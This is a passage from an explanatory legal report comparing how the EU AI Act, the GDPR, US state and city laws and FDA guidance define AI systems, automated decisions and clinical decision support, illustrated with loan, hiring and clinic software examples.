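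On the contradiction, the Commission can reasonably reply that Recital 12 describes the inference AI systems perform, which need not mean that the slightest inference turns software into AI. Without some minimum, a forecast based on last week's average temperature would count as AI, because its one number comes from data. The recital also refers to deriving "models or algorithms", whereas people choose the form of a regression model and derive only its weights from data.

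That reply conflicts with the Commission's guidelines. Paragraph 46 limits basic data processing to software that involves no learning at any stage. Paragraph 33 describes supervised learning as learning from examples that come with the correct answer. A bank does this when it fits a regression to past borrowers, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted".

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which gives limited support to the view that its definition covers logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring method. It would be odd for legislators to list credit scoring and leave that method out, but the entry would still cover plenty of other systems. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that 13 European banks taking part in workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. Singh and colleagues also noted in November 2025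 that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act.

In a formal opinion in March, the European Central Bank (2026) asked legislators to expressly exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when banks use either method alone for credit scoring. It argued that a small, stable set of weights fully explains the result and that banks' models already face extensive supervision. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL went further and asked for regression to be excluded from the definition of an AI system altogether.

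These are arguments for changing the law, which suggests that the current text doesn't clearly exclude regression. The argument from existing supervision is also incomplete, because bank supervisors are there to keep banks sound, while the AI Act is meant to protect applicants too. The European Central Bank acknowledges in the same opinion that banking supervisors generally won't or can't pursue breaches of the Act.

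The civil liberties group has the better argument on the text. A bank can still cite paragraph 42 to treat its regression as outside the Act, though a regulator that disagrees can cite the recital. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) unchanged.

### Two scorecards with nearly the same points

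Poretschkin offers a way to locate the boundary by asking how much of a program's logic comes from data.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Fixed rules, simple averages | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression | Disputed |
| 2 | Which of several listed options to use | Regression with automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
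| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision tree | Yes |
| 4 | How the program represents its input | Language model | Yes |

The scale covers only software that developers build from data, so it doesn't help with expert systems. To try it out, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, both ending in a logistic regression. A scorecard sorts each fact about a borrower into bands, such as ranges of monthly income, and gives points for each band. For the first card, a decision tree algorithm chose the bands and another automatic procedure chose which facts to include. For the second, a person drew the bands by hand using tables of default rates, and chose the facts with a standard statistical threshold.

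The two cards work almost equally well, and a clerk could apply either by hand. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the automated card ranks the one who repaid as safer 85.2% of the time, and the manual card 85.0%. Both cards award 8 points to borrowers with no recent payments 30 to 59 days late. They deduct 13 and 14 points for one such payment, and 28 and 29 points for two or more.

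The two scorecards may still differ in legal status. Poretschkin gives the whole system the level of its highest-ranking part, so the automated card reaches level 3 and is an AI system. The manual card stays at level 1, and if paragraph 42 excludes regression, it is not an AI system. Merging two similar bands doesn't lower the automated card's level, but discarding the algorithm's bands and drawing new ones does. On this view, a bank could take a scorecard out of the Act by having an analyst redraw its bands, with little noticeable change for applicants.

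A US bank supervisor would normally treat both cards as models, since statistical theory supports them and they estimate the chance of default. Under the EU Act, however, the manual card is arguably not an AI system. The language model that judges overtime meets the EU definition, but the American agencies exclude it.

### A program that calls a language model

The language model in the loan program clearly infers. The European Commission's examples of machine learning include language models that learn to predict the next piece of text in a sentence. The supplier of the rented language model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

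The ordinary code around the language model probably belongs to the same AI system. Article 3(1) defines a "system", and the Commission counts computer code, instructions and applications among a system's components. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) likewise reads the Act as covering both the core AI and its "surrounding code". The lender can't rely on the exclusion for rules defined "solely" by people, because the outcome also depends on how the language model classifies the overtime.

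The lender could reply that it runs two systems, a language model that labels overtime and a calculator that applies the limit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and mention agentic systems by name. That passage concerns several AI systems, not one AI system joined to ordinary code. For other boundary questions, the Commission recommends examining each case on its facts. Still, the split would gain the lender little, because the language model would still be helping to evaluate the applicant's credit.

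Being an AI system brings few duties by itself. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The heavy obligations apply to high-risk systems. One way a system can be high-risk is under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including credit and recruitment. The credit entry covers AI systems that providers intend to be used to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud.

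The loan program fits this entry if it handles ordinary consumer loans or mortgages, but not if it assesses only companies. In the draft, the European Commission also excludes "leisure/travel loans" and premium credit cards because it doesn't regard them as essential services, so the same code could be high-risk for a home loan but not for a holiday loan. A bank's internal model for calculating its capital requirements isn't high-risk either, unless the bank also intends it to assess individual borrowers.

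### The way out through Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk duties if its provider shows that it is intended for one of four limited roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
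- preparing for an assessment

A system needs to fill only one of the four roles to be exempt, and the provider decides whether it does. The European Commission nevertheless wants the exemptions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. All four exemptions are meant for systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

The loan program could qualify if its language model only sorted incoming files into mortgages, car loans and personal loans, because that would be a narrow procedural task. Writing a summary that recommends refusal would not count as preparation, because the Commission distinguishes general background information from a recommendation or evaluation of the case.

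Extracting figures from payslips is harder to classify. Recital 53 gives turning "unstructured data into structured data" as an example of a narrow procedural task, which fits the extraction step well. But the Commission, in its draft, denies the exemption to components whose outputs feed into a larger system and thereby materially influence an individual case. The income figure does this, and a misread digit can change the result. A lender that sells or uses the extraction tool separately, for officers who check the figures and make their own assessment, has a fair claim to the exemption, but the same tool inside the full loan program probably doesn't qualify.

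The full program faces a further obstacle because Article 6(3) withholds the exemption from any Annex III system that profiles people, whichever of the four roles it performs. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation, health or performance at work. Judging whether an applicant's overtime is stable counts as profiling because it evaluates the applicant's economic situation, while just copying the overtime figure into a form does not.

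The people profiled needn't be the applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its past practice. This would normally fit the third role, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reassess the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid its duties. The Commission's first proposal for amending the Act would have dropped the registration duty, and CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected. The duty is still in the May 2026 draft guidelines, which already reflect the amended dates.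 Without registration, outsiders would struggle to find out who had used the exemption.

### What applies now, and from when

The amending law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the legal information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that oversee compliance.

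| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system and first prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

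The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine when AI inside a product is high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't perform a safety function, but a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

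The Commission published the high-risk guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July, so their treatment of holiday loans and linked systems could still change. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

A loan program that a bank launches today is probably already an AI system, but the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 and may not apply to it even then. The European Commission explains in its draft that systems financial institutions put into service before the high-risk rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For credit scoring, it refers to the existing test in banking law for a material change to a model. That test was written for scorecards and similar statistical models, and it may be hard to apply when a supplier replaces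 the program's language model but the bank's own code stays the same.

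## Employment and data protection: an automated decision replaces or assists a person's judgment

The AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to the lender's program before December 2027, but applicants in the EU whom it refuses can already use Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article covers decisions that software makes alone, whether or not the software infers anything. So the 40% calculator, which falls outside the AI Act, still makes an automated decision under the GDPR if it refuses a loan with nobody involved.

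Laws on automated decisions mostly don't specify the technology. Whether they apply depends on how much the software contributes to a decision about a person, and the threshold differs from law to law. The table starts with the definition that requires the largest contribution.

| Law | Contribution required | Technique required | Output required | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing" | None | Any | May 2018 |
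| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | None | Any | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI | Score, classification, recommendation or similar | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" a decision | None | Any | 1 January 2027 |
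| California civil rights regulations | "makes a decision or facilitates" one | None | Any | 1 October 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | "take or support" decisions | None | Any | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The basic loan and job programs closely match these examples. The article also covers decisions made without profiling, because profiling is only one kind of automated processing it includes.

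The definition is narrow, but the EU Court of Justice reads the article as prohibiting any decision that meets it, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required more than a token gesture from the human reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, a clerk could get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by clicking "accept" on every refusal. A loan decision probably falls outside Article 22 if an officer rereads the payslips and reaches a view, but not if the officer just forwards the program's answer.

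In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in an omnibus on data law, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change the article. The new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. It keeps the word "solely", so it would make automated decisions easier to justify without changing which decisions the article covers.

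### When a score is already the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) on which of the two makes the decision.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

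The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that people with a poor score were refused a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court's main reason was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. A company could then avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

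The ruling doesn't make every score a decision, and the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If an employer buys fit ratings from a vendor and almost never interviews anyone who scores below 3, the rating itself is probably a decision, even though a recruiter signs each rejection. If recruiters often interview people with low ratings, it probably isn't. The answer depends on how the vendor's customers use the ratings, which the vendor may not know.

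The ruling's reach within a single company is less clear. The lender's own language model assesses the overtime, and no third party receives a score. The concern about evasion would still apply if the lender added a loan officer who approved everything, but the requirement for meaningful human review already addresses that.

### California's privacy rules left out the score that guides a person

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes the detailed rules under the state's consumer privacy law, considered a test much like the one in *SCHUFA* and dropped it. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. Software met the last condition if a person used its output as a "key factor", for example by treating a score as a primary factor in a significant decision.

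The final rules omit that condition. The definition that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes covers only technology that applies computation to personal information in order to "replace" or "substantially replace" a human decision. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a person counts as involved only if they:

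- know how to interpret and use the output
- review the output along with other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

These conditions are stricter than the word "replace" suggests. A recruiter who sees only the language model's fit rating isn't involved in the required sense, having reviewed nothing else. A recruiter who opens every CV but still follows the rating 99 times in 100 probably is involved, so the system would fall outside the definition. Under *SCHUFA*, if an outside vendor produced the rating, such consistent reliance would suggest that the rating was the decision.

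The CPPA said it made the change to concentrate "at this time" on the riskier use, in which no human is involved, and to make the rules simpler for businesses to apply. It also cited comments asking for closer alignment with other jurisdictions, and said it might widen the definition later. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* also reports political pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom, who urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry.

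The CPPA also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence". One commenter feared that companies would then claim their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition of automated decisionmaking technology, including technology that uses AI. This seems right, because a language model is a form of computation, and an employer does not exempt it by calling it AI.

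The duties include a notice before use and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. They apply only to "significant decisions", which concern financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The CPPA removed insurance and criminal justice from the list.

### New York City's three ways to "substantially assist"

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, covers software that helps screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Unlike the privacy laws, it applies only to software that is built with certain techniques and produces a certain form of output. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process counts only if it issues a "simplified output", such as a score, that the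 employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

In ordinary English a score that shapes a recruiter's view could easily count as substantial assistance. But the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, gave the phrase a narrower meaning. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets it only by doing one of three things:

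1. relying solely on the simplified output, with no other factors considered
2. giving the output more weight than any other criterion
3. using the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions

Suppose an employer combines a software score and an interview into one mark. If the score makes up 51% of the mark, the law applies. At 50%, the score doesn't carry "more" weight than the interview, so the law applies only if the employer lets the score overrule other conclusions.

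The job program is a harder case. It rejects anyone who lacks the required licence or has a fit rating below 3. The employer doesn't rely solely on the rating, and neither requirement obviously outweighs the other because failing either one leads to rejection. The employer could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover the program. The city could reply that the rating alone determines which licensed applicants go through, or that it overrules the favourable conclusion that the licence supports. The city's reply is better on substance, but the wording of the rule doesn't settle the matter. Without the rule, few people would doubt that the rating "substantially assists" the screening.

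The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made this objection when the department first proposed the three conditions. CDT (2022) called the reading "unjustifiably narrower" than the statute, since "substantial" ordinarily means considerable or important. In that proposal, the third condition covered outputs that "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The final rule kept only "overrule", so a score that moves an applicant from the top of a recruiter's list to the middle may no longer meet the condition.

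The department also defined the listed techniques as those that generate a prediction or classification and for which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters to improve accuracy. A points system in which a manager awards two points for each year of experience does not meet this definition. If a computer set the points by analyzing data on past hires, the system would probably meet it. Logistic regression, whose status under the AI Act is in dispute, is therefore likely to qualify, although an employer could argue that a person chose the inputs and the computer only weighted them.

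A language model meets the test less clearly than a scorecard does, because its developer set its parameters to improve its predictions of text, not its ratings of job applicants. That difference would be a weak defence, though, because the department's examples of simplified output include a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description.

Software that only translates or transcribes existing text fails the output test because it doesn't produce a simplified output. The job program's first step, which turns a CV into plain text, falls outside the definition when it runs alone. The definition covers the fit rating because it is a score.

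An employer using a covered tool needs an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, that compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Under the department's guidance on audits, a tool can be covered even if it only screens people early on and a person makes the final choice. The narrow reading limits how much weight an employer can give the output at a given stage without an audit, but it doesn't exempt early stages.

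### Colorado replaced its AI definition before it took effect

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American AI statute, which regulated "high-risk" artificial intelligence systems. Legislators repealed it before its effective date of 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The 2024 Act had come under pressure from several directions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered a preliminary injunction. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the Colorado law in an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that a bipartisan legislative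 committee recommended the changes.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's legal challenge could delay it. The law narrows companies' duties, since they no longer need to carry out impact assessments, more than it narrows the technology covered. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The output can be a prediction, a score or "other information", so a rule that people wrote by hand can qualify.

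Colorado's law imposes duties only where the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, lending and healthcare. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or classifying people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The job program's fit rating easily meets this standard. The rating doesn't have to outweigh every other criterion, so the argument about two equal requirements, which might work in New York, would fail in Colorado.

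The law still exempts using a system to summarise or organise information for human review, as long as the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. A summary that lists an applicant's overtime payments month by month would be exempt. If the language model added that the overtime "looks unstable" and the loan officer relied on that inference, the exemption would no longer apply.

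In Colorado, unlike under the California privacy rules, careful human review doesn't take a system out of scope. An applicant who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

Illinois law still depends on whether the employer uses AI. An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bars employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Like the EU's definition, the statute's definition of AI depends on inference, so it covers the job program's language model but not a hand-written filter for licences.

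### Any process that helps a person decide

California's civil rights regulations go further than Colorado's law because they cover software even if it doesn't change the outcome. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), written under the state's employment discrimination statute, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as hiring, promotion or pay.

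Under the regulations, a system "may" derive from artificial intelligence, machine learning, algorithms or statistics, so no particular technique is required, just as "may" makes adaptiveness optional in the AI Act. One of the examples is software that screens CVs "for particular terms or patterns", which a programmer can write in a few lines without any learning. Both halves of the job program qualify, and would still qualify if a recruiter made every final decision.

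A definition this broad could cover almost any software in an office, so the California Civil Rights Council excluded everyday tools, including word processors, spreadsheets, calculators, databases, spam filters and map navigation. The exclusion applies only if the tools "do not make a decision regarding an employment benefit".

The proviso is narrower than the main definition because it omits "facilitates". Three uses of one spreadsheet show the effect:

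- A manager uses it to store applicants' names and interview dates. It is excluded.
- A formula adds up interview scores, and the manager reads the totals before choosing. The spreadsheet facilitates a decision, but it doesn't make one, so it stays excluded.
- A formula marks everyone below 60 points "reject", and the employer sends the rejections without looking. The spreadsheet has made a decision, so the exclusion no longer applies.

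A purpose-built screening program that did only what the second spreadsheet does would be covered. So the product's category still matters in this case, even though the regulations have no test based on technique. The difference is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, but it means employers don't have to treat every table of interview scores as a regulated system.

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, later adopted a similar proviso, explaining that businesses "cannot avoid complying" by setting up the listed technologies to make significant decisions without people. Colorado's law excludes "calculators" and "databases" with no proviso, and it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or language models. A lender in Colorado might therefore argue that its 40% rule is just a calculator. A court would probably find that legislators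 didn't mean the word to cover a program that refuses loans, but in California the proviso would rule out the argument.

The civil rights definition can be broad because it adds few duties. It is unlawful to discriminate through an automated-decision system or any other "selection criteria", so an employer gains little by showing that its software is not such a system. The definition's most concrete effect is to require employers to keep the system's data for four years. They don't have to test for bias, although evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant if someone brings a claim.

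The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 combines a wide definition with heavier duties, but it applies only to companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms. The directive defines an automated decision-making system as one that the platform uses to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect the people who work through it, including decisions on recruitment, pay and the suspension of accounts. The definition does not require the system to use AI, so it covers a hand-written rule that suspends any courier with three late deliveries.

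Platforms must tell workers about these systems and have people oversee their effects, and a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive would cover the job program if a delivery company used it to recruit couriers, even if a recruiter approved every result, but not if a supermarket used the same code to recruit cashiers.

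### The case for following the person affected

These laws regulate how software affects a person's prospects, and the best argument for them is that different kinds of software can do a person the same harm. Suppose an employer uses software to reject everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Parents who took time off to raise children will do badly whether a manager wrote the rule or a language model learned to prefer unbroken careers. A law that covered only the language model would not protect parents rejected under the manager's rule.

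The California Civil Rights Council (2024) defined automated-decision systems by their effect on applicants and employees. It based this definition on concerns about discrimination, which experts had described in employment, housing and healthcare at its 2021 hearing on algorithms and bias.

The test also avoids some of the disputes over the AI Act. Nobody needs to decide whether a regression "infers", and a bank can't take its scorecard out of scope by asking an analyst to redraw the bands. Splitting a program into a language model and a calculator doesn't take it out of scope either if the combined process refuses the applicant.

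But these laws depend on facts that aren't in the software. An engineer can tell from the code whether a program contains a trained model, but not whether recruiters read the CVs or just look at the scores, and that may change during a busy week. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. Applicants are in a worse position because they usually can't see how much weight an employer gave to a score, and under New York's rule that weight determines whether they were entitled to a notice.

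Colorado's law partly solves this problem for suppliers. A developer must give its customers documentation only if the product was marketed, configured or licensed to materially influence consequential decisions. The supplier of a general-purpose language model may therefore not have to provide it for a use the supplier never offered, while the employer that built the job program around the model is still responsible.

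### The case for narrowing

The word "facilitates" is broad enough to cover software that schedules interviews, stores references or reminds managers about deadlines, because each of these could help someone make a decision about an employee. When Newsom vetoed California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in 2025, he objected that employers would have had to notify workers about "the most innocuous tools", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. If every job advertisement carries the same warning about automated systems, applicants will learn to ignore it, even when a program rejects them without anyone reading their application.

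A comment filed with the CPPA argued that a decision a person makes is not automated. It contended that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law, and that the agency had no power to use it to regulate human decisions. *SCHUFA* weakens the argument from European law, because the Court applied the term to a score that a lender used in making its own decision. The comment is more persuasive about the limits of what California's voters and legislators had authorised.

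Supporters of a narrow definition can also argue that someone is already accountable when a person makes the decision. A manager who rejects an applicant for an unlawful reason breaks discrimination law whether or not software scored the applicant. This argument assumes that the manager exercises judgment. If the manager nearly always follows the score, it is hard to tell whether the reason for a rejection came from the manager or the score.

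The complaint about innocuous tools is a convincing argument against costly duties but a much weaker one against a wide definition, because legislators can define systems broadly and tie the duties to how much an employer relies on them. California did this with its second attempt, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision using other relevant information. The state's Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

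In the spring, the California Senate analysed a version of SB 947 whose definition was close to New York's, with a list of techniques, a "simplified output" and the words "assist or replace". By September, CDF Labor Law (2026) described a different definition, which covered processes that make decisions or facilitate human ones, but still only if they were derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or other AI techniques. A hand-written rule to dismiss anyone who is late three times may therefore fall outside the law, even if the employer relies on it completely.

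Legislators also narrowed the law by replacing "worker" with "employee", dropping the "deactivation" of accounts from the decisions covered, and removing workers' right to sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Couriers who work as independent contractors would therefore have less protection from automated suspension in California than under the EU directive. SB 947's main duties also do not cover the job program, because rejecting an applicant is neither discipline nor dismissal.

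## Medical devices: the intended purpose decides, whatever the method

Whether medical device law covers a program depends on what its maker intends it for, while coverage under laws on automated decisions often depends on how a lender's or employer's staff use it. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The definition doesn't mention AI, learning or inference. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and must authorise many of them before sale.

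Congress narrowed the device definition in December 2016 by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes five categories of software function. One is administrative support, including appointment schedules, so the clinic program's booking step is not a device function. Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide about a patient. The program's urgency rating can escape regulation as a device only if it falls under this exclusion.

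### Four criteria, all of them required

Decision support must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. The table's examples come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance on the section.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system | Uses a radiologist's written report | Analyses the scan itself |
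| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a glucose sensor every 30 minutes |
| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches published guidelines | Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without disclosing what influenced them |

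The first two criteria sort software by its input. Repeated measurements form a "pattern", and software that interprets a pattern is a device function even if it does this in a single line of code. The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and its examples show how fine the line can be. Software may use a lung patient's average number of steps per day, but not five consecutive intervals between heartbeats.

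Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers fails Criterion 3, although the FDA leaves some low-risk products alone under separate policies. The output must also inform a healthcare professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.

The mammogram example shows how demanding criterion 4 is. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly described its purpose and users, and those users have time to think. The FDA still treats it as a device because clinicians can't tell which information the software took from the record or which variables drove the recommendation. They also don't know enough about the training and test data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

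### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria are in the statute, so they stayed the same. The agency changed how it reads some of them and when it will enforce the consequences.

The largest change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. In 2022, the FDA clearly treated software with "a single, specific, selected output" as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The agency still holds that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without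 action by Congress.

In one of its examples, the FDA would not regulate software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analysed spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose the infection, it would fail criterion 1 and the FDA would regulate it.

The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA hasn't explained how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The phrase could mean at least two things. One is that medicine offers only one reasonable option, but doctors can often choose among several antibiotics, for example. The other is that it's reasonable to present a single output. FDA staff came close to this second meaning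 at a public meeting in March, when they said discretion covers a single risk score where "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The second reading would exempt far more software.

The FDA also moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4. Software that supports a time-critical decision used to fail because of the kind of recommendation it made, and now fails because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which it says increases when people must act urgently. A long-term estimate of heart attack risk can therefore qualify for discretion, while a prediction for the next 24 hours does not. However, FDA staff added that some predictions of harm within a day could still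 meet criterion 4.

Opinions differ on how much the updates change. Cooley, another law firm, calls them incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The National Law Review notes that the FDA loosened positions it had "staunchly defended" in January 2025, when it rejected a petition. The change is large for a developer whose product gives one recommendation, since it can remove the need for FDA clearance.

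### What a clinician must be able to review

Under criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give a clinician:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the study results
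- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, and anything missing or unexpected in the input

Developers can take a different approach if it still makes independent review possible. Trade secrecy and complexity do not justify leaving out the basis of a recommendation. In 2026 the agency added that developers should put the most relevant information first, so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed by detail.

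A language model makes the third item difficult. A company that builds a clinical product on a rented language model can report its own test results but, like a bank in the same position, can't inspect the training data. Even developers of generative models typically can't know everything in their datasets, as the FDA observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee.

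Despite this difficulty, an FDA official said in March that software built on a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the program could show the published guideline it applied alongside the sentences in a referral letter that support its urgency rating. The clinician could then check the recommendation without knowing how the language model works. An explanation written by the language model would be weaker evidence because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

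### A rules engine and a language model face the same test

In August 2024 the FDA cleared a product from Amalgam Rx that calculates insulin doses using "rule-based protocols". According to Innolitics (2024), a consultancy that republishes FDA records, a clinician orders a dosing plan, the patient enters a fasting blood glucose reading each day, and the software returns the dose that the plan prescribes. The software would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system because people wrote all of its rules, but its intended purpose makes it a medical device regardless of the method.

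The FDA treated a newer product, UpDoc, in much the same way, although a language model handles part of it. UpDoc also gives insulin instructions to people with type 2 diabetes, who can report their readings by speaking or typing. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that it had received clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models, as the law firm McGuireWoods reports in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

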